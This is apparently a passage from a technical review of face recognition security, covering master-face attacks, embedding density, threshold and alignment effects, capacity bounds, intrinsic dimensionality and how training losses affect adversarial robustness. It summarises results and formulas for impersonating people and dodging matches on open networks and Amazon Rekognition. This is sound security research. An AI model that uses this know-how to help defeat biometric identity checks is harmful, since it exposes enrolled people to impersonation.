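Paik and colleagues looked for dense regions in networks that are in use now. They chose their points using one photograph each of 93,431 people, turned the points into faces, and tested the faces on two other collections, LFW and a set of one photograph each of 10,572 people from CASIA-WebFace. They targeted three open networks (ElasticFace, AdaFace and a version of ArcFace) and Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service. They allowed an attacker 5, 10 or 30 attempts and used the same number of randomly chosen faces as the baseline.

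The table shows the share of LFW photographs that the faces matched at an FMR of one in 10,000. The last column is for master faces that Paik and colleagues made with full access to a different ArcFace network.

| Target network | Attempts | Random faces | Master faces for this network | Master faces from another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace | 5 | 0.054% | 0.441% | 0.090% |
| ArcFace | 5 | 0.048% | 0.388% | 0.180% |
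| AdaFace | 5 | 0.046% | 0.175% | 0.090% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 5 | 0.049% | 0.143% | 0.039% |
| ElasticFace | 30 | 0.325% | 1.685% | 1.183% |
| ArcFace | 30 | 0.286% | 1.510% | 1.415% |
| AdaFace | 30 | 0.273% | 0.897% | 1.080% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 30 | 0.294% | 0.817% | 0.468% |

Master faces made for the target network always beat chance. Across all thresholds, both collections and all numbers of attempts, the gain was 1.63- to 9.50-fold on the open networks and 1.75- to 6.57-fold on Amazon's service, so attackers can still exploit unevenness in the embeddings of current networks. But the absolute rates are far below those of 2021. At an FMR of one in a thousand, ten master faces matched 4.7% of LFW photographs on ElasticFace, whereas nine had covered 43.82% of the people on FaceNet.

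The largest gains are also the least certain. The 9.50-fold gain compares 0.076% with 0.008%, at five attempts and an FMR of one in 100,000. Judging by the steps between the reported rates, the test used about 7,700 LFW photographs, so this is about six matches against an expected 0.6. The 6.57-fold gain on Amazon's service comes from only three or four matches, and the same test on CASIA-WebFace gave a 1.75-fold gain. Amazon's result for 30 attempts at an FMR of one in 10,000 is more reliable. The master faces matched about 110 people in CASIA-WebFace, and random faces matched about 35. All the rates may be slightly optimistic, because Paik and colleagues report results for the search settings that worked best.

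A small gain in the chance of matching each person matters more when a system searches a whole gallery. By Paik and colleagues' formula for identification, five random faces with a match rate of 0.054% have a 10% chance of at least one false match in a gallery of about 195 people. Five master faces with a match rate of 0.441% have the same chance in a gallery of only 24 people.

The transfer results complicate the earlier finding that master faces do not carry over between networks. With five attempts on LFW, master faces made for another network did worse than chance on Amazon's service and about two to four times better than chance on the open networks. With 30 attempts, they beat chance on all four targets, by a factor of 1.6 on Amazon's service and 3.6 to 4.9 on the open networks. On AdaFace, they did slightly better than the faces made for AdaFace. The networks evidently share some dense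 regions. Paik and colleagues did not report whether the same individuals matched on different networks, which would show how much exposure depends on the person rather than the network.

On Amazon's service, the five master faces looked like white men, but the people they matched included women and people who were not white. Paik and colleagues show examples of these matches but don't give rates for each group. They attribute the master faces' appearance to the method that turns points into images, which draws on a collection dominated by white men. Visible resemblance to a master face is therefore a poor guide to whether a person is vulnerable.

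### How alignment and the threshold change coverage

In *Pairwise Accuracy Is Not Security*, Nazari (2026) measured how coverage depends on choices outside the network itself, such as face alignment and the match threshold. The report covers six networks and searches for nine points among the 5,749 people in LFW. One alignment method uses the MTCNN detector and leaves a 44-pixel margin around the face, while the other uses RetinaFace and aligns five facial landmarks. Nazari set the threshold for a target FMR of 0.001, rounding to either a stricter or a looser value.

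| Network | MTCNN, stricter | RetinaFace, looser | RetinaFace, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace | 47.2% | 24.6% | 0.23% |
| ArcFace | 45.7% | 21.4% | 0.45% |
| AdaFace, convolutional | 32.3% | 22.5% | 0.37% |
| AdaFace, transformer | 6.6% | 28.8% | 2.4% |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 37.3% | 58.1% | 41.4% |
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 24.2% | 34.8% | 25.6% |

With CosFace and the stricter rounding, changing only the alignment method reduced coverage from 47.2% to 0.23%. LFW benchmark accuracy barely changed, from 99.65% to 99.58%. On both versions of FaceNet, RetinaFace gave slightly higher coverage than MTCNN, so neither alignment method is safer for every network.

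Nazari does not establish why alignment has such a large effect. Poorly aligned crops may share features unrelated to identity, such as the position of the face or the visible background. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that whole photographs made strangers' embeddings more similar for this reason. If the same happens with MTCNN crops, the square-root relation would make the centres of large groups much closer to their members.

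The rounding effect arises because each fold of the LFW benchmark contains only 300 pairs of different people, so the FMR measured in a fold must be a multiple of 1/300 and can't equal the target of 0.001. Rounding down gives 0 and rounding up gives 0.0033, more than three times the target, which is why Nazari reports rates of 0 and about 0.003. A fold with no false matches is also weak evidence of a strict threshold, since the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

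Pooling all ten folds would give 3,000 pairs, so an FMR of 0.001 would mean three false matches. That count is still compatible with true rates from about 0.02% to 0.29%. Comparing all 5,749 people with one another would give a much better estimate, because it produces 16.5 million pairs.

The threshold is also poorly determined, because every value between two neighbouring scores produces the same decisions and therefore the same measured FMR. Nazari tried 10,000 evenly spaced thresholds in each fold, and the closest ones on either side of the first false match would be almost identical. But the two reported thresholds differ by 5% to 11%, so the procedure evidently picks values further away, where the benchmark provides no basis for choosing between them.

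For CosFace, the two thresholds are distances of 1.132 and 1.262, which correspond to cosine similarities of 0.36 and 0.20. Paik and colleagues calibrated open networks on a much larger collection and found an FMR of one in a thousand at similarities of 0.18 to 0.23, and one in 100,000 at 0.29 to 0.34. The networks and image preparation differ, but the comparison suggests that the actual FMRs at Nazari's two "0.001" thresholds differ by a factor of about a hundred or more. If so, the drop in CosFace's coverage from 24.6% to 0.23% is mostly due to the much stricter threshold.

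Such a change can't be detected from benchmark accuracy. Half of the benchmark's pairs show different people, so raising the FMR from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 lowers accuracy by only about 0.05 percentage points. The stricter setting also has little effect on genuine users of CosFace, where false rejections rise from 0.80% to 0.83%. On the FaceNet network trained on CASIA-WebFace, false rejections rise from 6.5% to 12.0%, and nine points in the embedding space still cover 41.4% of people at the stricter setting.

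The threshold may also explain part of the alignment effect. Nazari applied the same rounding rule to both alignment methods but gives the resulting thresholds only for RetinaFace. If the rule produced a looser threshold for MTCNN crops, that would also raise coverage. Calibrating both methods on millions of pairs would separate the two causes.

The lowest figures are probably too low as well. CosFace's 0.23% is 13 people, fewer than two for each of the nine points. Yet in another test with the same settings, Nazari almost always found a single point that matched four randomly chosen people. Nine such points, each matching a separate group of four, would match 36 people, or 0.63%. The search therefore missed better solutions, and the gap between the two alignment methods on CosFace is at most about 75-fold, not the reported 200-fold.

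Nazari also altered an ordinary photograph to move its embedding towards each of the nine points. With MTCNN alignment, the images kept 88% to 97% of the points' coverage and matched 45.7% of people on CosFace. With RetinaFace alignment, they kept only 32% to 55%, so how well a point's coverage carries over to an image depends partly on how photographs are aligned.

### Faces that share an attribute

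People in a dense region may share attributes such as race and gender. In *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) find that the embedding space has structure at several scales, although training uses only identity labels. This structure reflects facial attributes such as hair colour and properties of the photograph such as contrast. Some crowding may therefore come from similarities between photographs rather than between people.

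Kim and colleagues propose that faces sharing an attribute occupy a common subspace. They collected the embeddings of faces with the same label, such as 45,986 photographs of men, and computed the main directions in which those embeddings vary. They mixed these directions in different proportions and converted the mixtures into face images. If the directions span a subspace for the attribute, every resulting face should have that attribute. Most did for gender, race, glasses and baldness, but results were less consistent for hats and for children under ten.

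This evidence is largely visual and depends on the program that turns embeddings into images. One such program made almost every face look like a white man, whatever the attribute. Kim and colleagues suspect that this program was incompatible with embeddings of length one.

Embeddings can share a subspace without forming a dense region. A subspace of 100 dimensions has room for 100 embeddings at right angles to one another, and no two of them would match. Embeddings from outside the subspace can also match points in it. By the *k*/*d* rule, even a randomly placed embedding has a similarity of about 0.44 to the nearest point in such a subspace, which is enough for a match on most of the open networks discussed here.

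Kim and colleagues used this property to generate faces that show a chosen attribute but match a person who lacks it. With access to similarity scores from the target network, their method succeeded for 74% to nearly 100% of targets in one set of tests on LFW, depending on the attribute. This helps explain how master faces that look like white men can match women and people of other races.

Faces that share an attribute form a dense region if they are, on average, similar to one another. Even when two groups occupy subspaces of the same size, the centre of the group with the higher average similarity will match more of its members.

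### Which people and which images are at risk

A person on file whose reference embedding lies in a crowded region is more likely to match a face that also matches many others. Shmelkin and colleagues report anecdotally, without publishing data, that the same faces recur among false matches. This exposure does not depend on anyone making a small change to a particular photograph, so coverage alone cannot rank images by the smallest change needed to attack them.

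Neighbours do not affect dodging against one stored reference. In impersonation, people near the chosen target do not change a given attacker's clean margin, but they do mean that more potential attackers start close to the target.

Density around the altered photograph should matter most when the attacker is content to match anyone in a gallery. The clean margin is then the gap between the threshold and the most similar enrolled person:

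minimum l2 budget ≈ min over *j* of (τ − *s*ⱼ) / ‖∇*s*ⱼ(*x*)‖₂

Here *s*ⱼ is the image's similarity to person *j*, and every *s*ⱼ starts below the threshold. Suppose strangers' similarities follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the threshold is 0.30. The closest of 100 enrolled people will have a similarity of about 0.15 on average, and the closest of 10,000 about 0.23. The larger gallery roughly halves the margin below the threshold, from 0.15 to 0.07. A photograph in a crowded region would start even closer to the threshold.

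*Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?* reports results in line with this. The three attackers in the study were more likely to succeed when the gallery was larger, or when it was made up of people of similar race and gender to the attacker. The study is too small to estimate the size of either effect, and it did not count neighbours in embedding space.

Differences in sensitivity could still hide or mimic the effect of density. Kim and colleagues ran a 20-step PGD dodging attack on LFW and on FairFace, a dataset in which more than three quarters of the faces are not white. With full access to the network and an l2 budget of 0.25, the attack succeeded on 26.4% of LFW images and 89.9% of FairFace images. At a budget of 0.75, it succeeded on 99.8% of both. FairFace images therefore tended to have smaller minimum budgets, perhaps because the network had seen fewer similar faces in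 training, though differences in image quality could also have contributed.

The FairFace images, which were the most vulnerable to white-box attack, were among the least vulnerable when Kim and colleagues tested the altered images on a second network. At the smaller budget, the attack transferred for 1.0% of FairFace images and 6.3% of LFW images. At the larger budget, it transferred for 5.3% and 87.6%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the two networks arrange such faces differently. If so, a density map from one network would be least reliable for the groups worst represented in the training data.

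No published study appears to have tested whether the density of a person's nearest neighbours predicts how easily an attacker can impersonate that person. Li and colleagues come closest. They measured the noise each attacker needed for each target, but they grouped people by visible attributes and did not measure density. A direct test would count each enrolled person's neighbours in one set of photographs, then find the least noise that attackers from a separate set need to impersonate that person. It would have to compare targets with the same starting similarity to the attacker. Otherwise, a positive result might only show that people in crowded regions resemble more of the attackers to begin with.

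## How much overlap between identities high dimension alone produces

Nazari also tested small groups, drawing between 2 and 40 people at random from LFW, with one photograph each, and searching for a single embedding that matched as many of them as possible. The test used RetinaFace alignment and the stricter threshold, the settings that had given the lowest coverage on most networks. For groups of two to four people, the search almost always found an embedding that matched everyone, and Nazari reports the same pattern on all six networks. Nazari concludes that every network has dense regions that no choice of alignment or threshold can remove.

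That conclusion depends on a comparison with an ideal network. Nazari assumes that in such a network, one embedding could match only one person in a group of *N*, a share of 1/*N*. But in a high-dimensional space, one point can match several people even if their embeddings are far apart. The calculation below is this reference's own.

### A shared match without a dense region

Take *N* people whose embeddings *y*₁, …, *y*_N are unit vectors at right angles to one another. Add them up and scale the sum to length one:

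*c* = (*y*₁ + … + *y*_N) / √*N*

The point *c* has a cosine similarity of 1/√*N* to each of the *N* perpendicular vectors. No point can have a higher similarity to all *N* at once. A unit vector's squared similarities to *N* perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so the smallest squared similarity is at most 1/*N*.

Nazari's stricter threshold for CosFace is a distance of 1.132, or a cosine similarity of 0.359. For any seven perpendicular identities, a single embedding can match all of them, because it can have a similarity of 1/√7, or 0.378, to each. With eight, the shared similarity can be at most 1/√8, or 0.354, which is below the threshold. This overlap doesn't require a dense region. ArcFace has the same threshold, and the thresholds for the two versions of AdaFace allow ten identities to share a match.

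Strangers' embeddings are only roughly perpendicular. If every pair in the group has the same similarity *r*, the centre's similarity to each member becomes

√((1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) / *N*)

Setting this equal to the threshold τ gives the smallest *r* at which the whole group shares a match, (*N*τ² − 1) / (*N* − 1). The table uses the FaceNet version trained on CASIA-WebFace, whose stricter threshold is a distance of 0.958, or a similarity of 0.541.

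| People in the group | Smallest *r*, CosFace | Smallest *r*, FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.74 | −0.41 |
| 3 | −0.31 | −0.06 |
| 4 | −0.16 | 0.06 |
| 7 | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 40 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Very many | 0.13 | 0.29 |

On CosFace, a single point can match four people even if their embeddings are somewhat less similar than perpendicular vectors. An embedding space without dense regions would therefore produce Nazari's success with groups of up to four. It would also produce the results for larger groups. Nazari reports that coverage of 40 people stayed well above 1/40, or 2.5%, but a point that matches seven people with perpendicular embeddings covers 17.5% of the 40.

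On FaceNet, three people can share a match even if their embeddings are perpendicular, but four need an *r* of about 0.06. If the search succeeded for nearly every group of four, strangers' similarities on this network probably average more than that. Clusters could cause this, but so could embeddings that all lean slightly towards one side of the sphere. The evidence is thin, because Nazari ran only five groups of each size, and five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%.

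No network could reach Nazari's ideal at the CosFace threshold. Each person's acceptance region, the set of all points that match that person, is a cap extending about 69 degrees from the person's embedding, so two regions are disjoint only if their centres are more than 138 degrees apart. No three identities can have disjoint regions, however the network is trained, because at least two of any three unit vectors are within 120 degrees of each other. The squared length of the three vectors' sum is 3 plus twice the sum of their pairwise cosines, and it can't be negative, so the cosines average at least −1/2. For perpendicular identities to have disjoint regions, the threshold would have to exceed 0.707. MobileFace would then reject most genuine users, since two images of one person typically have a similarity of only about 0.58 on that network.

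An attacker can still exploit this overlap. Nazari altered a photograph of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton so that ArcFace matched it to all four Beatles, and did the same with photographs of Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li. When the targets were a group of scientists, success ranged from 25% to 100%, depending on the starting photograph and the perturbation budget. The shared point almost always exists for a group of four, but some photographs are harder to move there than others.

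By the square-root relation, one point can match everyone in a very large group on CosFace only if the members' average similarity to one another is at least 0.13. High dimension alone does not produce that much similarity.

### How many people fit on the sphere

In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, Terhörst and colleagues assumed an ideal network in which no two people match each other, and asked what share of them a master face could match. This ideal is weaker than Nazari's because it allows acceptance regions to overlap.

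Their argument uses two counts. The face capacity is the largest number of points that fit on the sphere with every pair further apart than the threshold distance. The maximum coverage is the largest number of such points that can lie within the threshold distance of one master face. Dividing the maximum coverage by the face capacity gives the largest share of a full sphere that one master face could match.

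Terhörst and colleagues computed capacity and coverage for 3 to 10 dimensions, fitted curves to the results and extrapolated them to 128 and 512 dimensions. The fitted capacity grows exponentially with dimension, while the fitted coverage grows only with the cube of the dimension. For 512 dimensions and a distance of 1.18, which they associate with a false match rate (FMR) of one in a thousand, their formulas give a capacity of about 10¹⁰⁶ and a coverage of about 4.5 million, so the share covered is practically zero.

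They advise readers to use these formulas only for a general idea of the magnitudes, but the formulas may not be reliable even for that. Ji, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Colliding Biometric Identities for Digital Entities*, computed a guaranteed minimum for the same kind of capacity. They averaged the ArcFace embeddings of each of 360,232 people and found that 269 of the 512 principal directions held over 95% of the variation. On a sphere in 269 dimensions, at least 74 billion points fit with every pair below a similarity of 0.391. The formula from Terhörst and colleagues gives about 10⁶⁰ for the same setting. The two figures are consistent, because the true capacity may far exceed the minimum, but the gap between them leaves its size very uncertain.

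The coverage curve has a clearer problem, because coverage also grows exponentially. If people's embeddings all have exactly the threshold similarity τ to a master face, each embedding is the sum of a shared part in the direction of the master face and a remainder at right angles to it. Two of these people fail to match each other if the cosine between their remainders is below τ/(1 + τ). For τ = 0.391 that limit is 0.281, and the bound that Ji and colleagues used then guarantees that one master face could match about 700,000 people who do not match one another.

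Far fewer people still fit around a master face than on the whole sphere, because the limit for people around it, τ/(1 + τ), is always stricter than τ. Even an enormous number of matches can be a tiny share of the sphere's capacity. But real galleries don't come close to filling the sphere, so the ratio between the two capacities does not limit what share of a gallery an attacker can match.

These capacities also treat each person as a single point. *On the Capacity of Face Representation* (Gong, Boddeti and Jain, 2017) allowed for variation between a person's photographs by dividing the volume the whole population occupies by the volume one person occupies. For FaceNet at an FMR of 1%, the upper bound was 27,000 people if everyone varied as much as the most variable person in a difficult test collection, 500 million if everyone varied as much as the median person, and 1.6 × 10¹⁴ if everyone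 varied as little as the least variable. *On the Biometric Capacity of Generative Face Models* (2023) uses a similar ratio, of the areas of two spherical caps.

Razeghi (2026), in *On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification*, proves that if each person's images fill a cap of angular radius ρ, two people's centres must be at least arccos τ + 2ρ apart to rule out every false match. At the CosFace threshold τ, a radius of only 10.5 degrees raises this minimum to about 90 degrees. A sphere in 512 dimensions can hold at most 1,024 points that far apart. Separating every photograph perfectly is therefore far harder than separating one point per person.

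### Local intrinsic dimensionality

A different way to describe a neighbourhood is by how fast neighbours accumulate with distance, rather than by how many there are. Let *F*(*t*) be the chance that a random embedding lies within distance *t* of a given point. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at that point is

LID = limit of *t F*′(*t*) / *F*(*t*) as *t* approaches 0

If the neighbours fill *m* dimensions evenly, *F*(*t*) grows in proportion to *t*^*m* and the LID is *m*. Doubling the radius then multiplies the number of neighbours by 2^*m*. Researchers commonly estimate the LID with the Hill estimator, which is −1 divided by the average of ln(*d*ᵢ/*d*_k), where *d*₁ to *d*_k are the distances to the *k* nearest neighbours.

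Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, link this quantity to attacks. Suppose an attacker moves a point straight towards its *k*-th nearest neighbour, hoping to make that neighbour the nearest. They prove that it is enough to cover a fraction of the distance just above

1 − (2*k*)^(−2/LID)

For the hundredth neighbour, this is 48% of the distance when the LID is 16, 19% when it is 50 and 10% when it is 100. Higher dimensionality therefore makes neighbours easier to reorder.

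The proof assumes Euclidean distance, a LID that changes continuously around the point, and a move of less than half the distance. It holds only as the number of data points goes to infinity with *k* fixed. It defines a neighbour's rank by the number of points expected to be closer. In tests on image features, Amsaleg and colleagues found that the required fraction fell as the LID rose. For a billion local image descriptors, only 22 of 10,000 query points needed more than the formula allows. For the smaller ImageNet and CIFAR-10 collections, the results lay on both sides of the curve.

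*High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to search engines that rank items by similarity. To lift an item from rank *k*ₓ to rank *k*ₜ, the required fraction becomes 1 − (*k*ₜ/*k*ₓ)^(1/LID). *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality neighborhood* (Furon, 2020) shows that a move of this size succeeds only with a certain probability, and derives the exact distribution, assuming that distances from the query are independent and follow a power law near zero. For a lift from rank 100 to rank 1 at a LID of 50, the 2020 formula from Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues gives a move of 8.8% of the distance. Under Furon's distribution, that move works only 37% of the time, and a 95% chance of success requires a move of 14% of the distance.

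These theorems concern ranks, whereas face verification uses a fixed distance threshold, which can reverse the effect of a high LID. Suppose two faces each have 100 people within a distance of 1.3. If the number of neighbours grows with distance as a power law with an exponent of 16, about 11 of those people are within the CosFace threshold of 1.132. With an exponent of 50, the expected number is 0.1. The face with the higher LID has fewer matches, although an attacker could reorder its neighbours more easily. The theorems also concern movement in the embedding space, so predicting a pixel budget also requires the local sensitivity.

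No published study appears to have measured the LID of individual face embeddings. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (Gong, Boddeti and Jain, 2018) estimated one value for each whole network, 12 for FaceNet and 16 for SphereFace. They measured distances along a graph of neighbouring embeddings and found the dimension at which a sphere would have a similar distribution of distances. These values describe a curved surface and can't replace the 269 dimensions that Ji and colleagues found. If embeddings were spread evenly over a flat 16-dimensional subspace, about a fifth of pairs of strangers would have a similarity above 0.2, but on current open networks only about one pair in a thousand does.

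Research on adversarial attacks has used LID mainly to detect them. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) reports that attacked CIFAR-10 images have higher LID than normal or noisy ones, and *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) analyses how a perturbation changes LID. Neither result shows that a clean image's LID predicts how easy it is to attack.

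Anyone who does measure local intrinsic dimensionality on faces should expect low estimates, because it is defined in the limit of zero distance and neighbouring faces are far apart. If 10,000 people are spread evenly over a sphere in 512 dimensions, a person's nearest neighbour is typically about 80 degrees away. At that distance, the ratio *t F*′(*t*)/*F*(*t*) is only about 150, although the sphere's surface has 511 dimensions.

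### A null model for density

Showing that a network has dense regions requires comparing it with a network that has none. The simplest null model is the same number of people placed uniformly at random on a sphere, with the same threshold and the same search for shared matches.

*ArcFace* (2018), which introduced the network of that name, uses this model to argue that 512 dimensions have room for very many identities. Its formula for the smallest angle between identities treats the sphere as locally flat, which works only when that angle is small. For 10,000 people in 512 dimensions, the formula gives 56 degrees, but a calculation with the sphere's actual curvature puts the closest pair about 76 degrees apart. A density test based on the formula would greatly overestimate how close neighbours are by chance, and could miss real crowding.

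For shared matches, a limit follows from the length of an average. If one point matches *k* people, the mean of their embeddings must be at least τ long. For *k* random directions in *d* dimensions with *k*τ² above 1, the probability of this is at most

exp(−(*d*/2)(*k*τ² − 1 − ln(*k*τ²)))

Multiplying that probability by the number of possible groups of *k* people gives an upper bound on the chance that any such group exists. The table shows roughly the value of *k* at which this bound drops below 1 for the 5,749 people in LFW, so a single point is unlikely to match more than that many people.

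| CosFace threshold | Even sphere, 512 dimensions | Even sphere, 269 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter (0.359) | 18 people (0.3%) | 28 people (0.5%) |
| Looser (0.204) | 115 people (2.0%) | 290 people (5.0%) |

Nazari's best single point for CosFace with the older MTCNN alignment matched 9.3% of people, more than any limit in the table allows. Nazari does not give the threshold for that alignment, but unless it was looser still, the embeddings must have been unevenly spread. With RetinaFace and the looser threshold, nine points covered 24.6% of people. This result is less conclusive because nine points could cover at most 18% of people on the 512-dimensional sphere but up to 45% on the 269-dimensional one. A simulation with the same search would probably give values below these limits. At the stricter threshold, the nine points covered only 0.23%, less than the limit for evenly spread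 embeddings.

Testing on new people avoids choosing a dimension. If faces were spread evenly over the sphere, a point fitted to one group of people would match a second group only at the false match rate (FMR), however well it fit the first. The master faces that Paik and colleagues tested on separate collections matched more often than that on every network, which is much better evidence of uneven density than the small-group test.

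Embeddings of different people are very similar more often than high dimension alone would produce. If embeddings were spread evenly in 269 dimensions, one pair of strangers in 200 million would have a cosine similarity above 0.34. On the open networks that Paik and colleagues calibrated, up to one pair in 100,000 does, about 2,000 times as many. Some of the excess may come from relatives, or from photographs of one person filed under two names. Some may come from the overall shape of the embeddings, which vary much more in a few directions than in others. A stricter null model would draw random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real embeddings and scale them to length one. Any remaining excess would then have to come from finer structure.

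The null model also shows how much the number of matches should vary between people by chance. At an FMR of one in a thousand, a person in LFW matches 5.7 others on average. If embeddings were spread evenly over the sphere, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution, and about five of the 5,749 people would match 15 or more others without being in a dense region. For local impostor density to predict who is vulnerable, the counts have to vary more than this, and the same people have to have high counts when different photographs are used.

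## Training margins and other differences between whole networks

Networks differ in how many people one master face can match and in how much pixel change a typical attack needs. Researchers have tried to trace these differences to the training loss, the architecture and the training data. They have been particularly interested in the training margin because it pushes identities apart in the embedding space.

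### How a training margin works

During training, a face network learns one direction on the sphere for each person in the training data. Let θ_y be the angle between an image's embedding and its own person's direction, and θ_k the angle to person *k*'s direction. A common loss for one image is

loss = −log( e^(*h* cos θ_y) / Σ_k e^(*h* cos θ_k) )

The sum runs over everyone in the training data, and *h* is a fixed scale, such as 64. Once cos θ_y clearly exceeds every other cosine, the loss is close to zero and training hardly moves the image's embedding further.

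A training margin *m* makes the loss harder to satisfy by changing the term for the image's own person, wherever it appears:

- CosFace replaces cos θ_y with cos θ_y − *m*.
- ArcFace replaces it with cos(θ_y + *m*).
- SphereFace, an earlier network, uses cos(*m*θ_y).

Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.5 with its own person's direction and 0.2 with the nearest other person's. With *m* = 0.35, CosFace lowers the 0.5 to 0.15, which is below 0.2, so training keeps pulling the image towards its own person's direction. With *m* = 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, ArcFace increases the image's angle from 60 to 89 degrees, which lowers the cosine to 0.02. ArcFace's penalty varies with the angle, taking 0.48 off the cosine at 60 degrees but only 0.28 at 20 degrees.

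These losses depend on the positions of the training images' embeddings and contain no term for how far an embedding moves when the pixels change. If training doubled every clean margin but also doubled the gradient of the similarity, the estimated minimum budgets would stay the same.

A network must be somewhat sensitive to pixel changes to separate identities, because two photographs are a fixed distance apart in pixels. Suppose two strangers' crops differ by a root-mean-square of 40 levels and their embeddings are perpendicular, and so 1.41 apart. Along the straight line between the crops, the embedding must then move by at least 0.035 per level on average. But Yang and colleagues could make ArcFace match a typical pair of strangers with a change of only 0.64 levels. If that pair started out perpendicular, the embedding moved by about 0.45 per level, about 13 times as fast. A network could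 therefore, in principle, keep identities just as far apart while being much less sensitive to an attack.

### Five losses on one architecture

RobFR, the 2020 benchmark, includes five networks that share the IResNet50 architecture but use different losses. Yang and colleagues attacked them with full access, using the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), which uses optimisation to search for the smallest successful change. It produced smaller changes than their other attacks on all 15 networks. The table gives the median root-mean-square change, in levels out of 255, and the thresholds converted to cosine similarities.

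| Loss | Threshold | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax, no training margin | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| SphereFace | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| AM-Softmax | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| CosFace | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| ArcFace | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

The differences in dodging may be due as much to the thresholds as to the losses. CosFace and ArcFace have the lowest thresholds, which makes dodging harder, and dodging attacks on them needed the largest changes. Thresholds don't explain the impersonation results. AM-Softmax has the highest threshold, which should make impersonation harder, yet impersonation attacks on it needed the smallest change. The network trained without a margin was the hardest to fool into accepting the wrong person.

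AM-Softmax and CosFace are two names for the same formula, so the gap between their networks, 0.11 for dodging and 0.06 for impersonation, must come from something other than the formula, such as the size of the margin or chance variation in training. For dodging, that gap is most of the range across all five losses. For impersonation, plain softmax leads the next best network by 0.08, only slightly more than the 0.06 gap. With one network per loss, the test gives no good reason to think that a training margin makes faces more or less vulnerable.

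Yang and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than the loss. They base this on seven networks with CosFace's loss and different architectures, whose median changes ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 for dodging and from 0.39 to 0.55 for impersonation. The dodging range is wider than the range across losses, but the impersonation range is narrower. Larger networks tended to resist better. MobileFace is an exception. It is the smallest of the seven, with 1.2 million parameters, but dodging it took a larger change than dodging four others with up to three times as many parameters.

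A master's report, *Metric learning versus classification for facial recognition model robustness against adversarial attack* (2024), found that a ResNet-50 trained with the triplet loss, which compares images three at a time, did best under attack. SENet, trained with an ordinary classification loss, did worst. The two networks differ in architecture as well as loss, so the result does not show which mattered.

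### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training had a much larger effect than any choice of loss. Yang and colleagues trained networks on images attacked with a budget of 8 levels, then measured the median l-infinity budget that BIM needed. With CosFace's loss, the median rose from 1.78 levels for the ordinary IResNet50 network to 9.83 for dodging, and from 1.09 to 10.02 for impersonation. With ArcFace's loss, it rose from 1.72 to 9.89 for dodging and from 1.25 to 11.42 for impersonation. The architecture cannot explain the increase, since Kim and colleagues report that both adversarially trained networks also use IResNet50.

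The choice of loss made almost no difference to dodging after adversarial training. The median budget was 9.88 for both SphereFace and AM-Softmax. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on LFW, from 99.7% to 86.2% for CosFace and 87.7% for ArcFace. BIM took only 20 steps, so a stronger attack might succeed with smaller budgets.

Zhong and Deng (2019), in *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization*, had already tried applying a margin to attacked images. For a source image *x* and a photograph *t* of someone else, their method looks for a small perturbation δ that moves the embedding of *x* towards that of *t*. It then adds a penalty to the training loss:

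max(0, *m* + ‖*f*(*x* + δ) − *f*(*x*)‖² − ‖*f*(*x* + δ) − *f*(*t*)‖²)

The penalty is zero only if the attacked image's similarity to its own clean copy exceeds its similarity to the target by at least *m*/2. Zhong and Deng set *m* between 0.2 and 1.4, so the required difference ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

The researchers compared three ways of training a ResNet-50 with the ArcFace loss. They then used every photograph in LFW to try to impersonate five targets, with full access to the network, a perturbation budget of 10 levels and a false match rate (FMR) of one in a thousand. The table shows how often impersonation succeeded.

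| Training data | ArcFace alone | ArcFace and attacked images | ArcFace and the new penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 100% | 49.5% | 27.4% |
| VGGFace2 | 100% | 63.8% | 35.6% |
| MS1M | 100% | 62.6% | 61.4% |

All these networks were trained with a margin of 0.3 to 0.5 radians, which on its own stopped essentially no attacks. Also applying a margin to attacked images helped, and accuracy on LFW changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. The penalty's advantage over adding attacked images alone almost disappeared on MS1M, which has by far the most identities. The attack took only about 12 steps and closely resembled the one used in training, so a longer attack would probably succeed more often.

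Zhong and Deng also isolated the training margin by training the same ResNet-18 architecture on handwritten digits with plain softmax and with ArcFace. ArcFace raised accuracy from 10.4% to 28.6% under FGSM, from 0.0% to 1.7% under BIM, and from 6.0% to 24.7% under an iterative attack aimed at a chosen wrong digit. Adding the new penalty raised accuracy under BIM much further, to about 98% with either loss.

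### Comparing complete systems

When published systems differ in loss, data and architecture, comparing them can show which does better but not why. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested five systems: VGGFace, FaceNet and three ArcFace networks of different depths. The ArcFace networks shared a training dataset that neither VGGFace nor FaceNet used.

Tong and colleagues conclude that ArcFace tends to be more robust. The clearest support comes from attacks in which a single pattern had to work on 20 photographs. Using PGD with a budget of 8 levels, these attacks succeeded on 3% to 8% of images for the ArcFace networks, 15% for VGGFace and 21% for FaceNet. But when the attacker knew neither the architecture nor the training data and altered each photograph separately, PGD succeeded on 81% to 87% of images for the ArcFace networks and only 40% for VGGFace.

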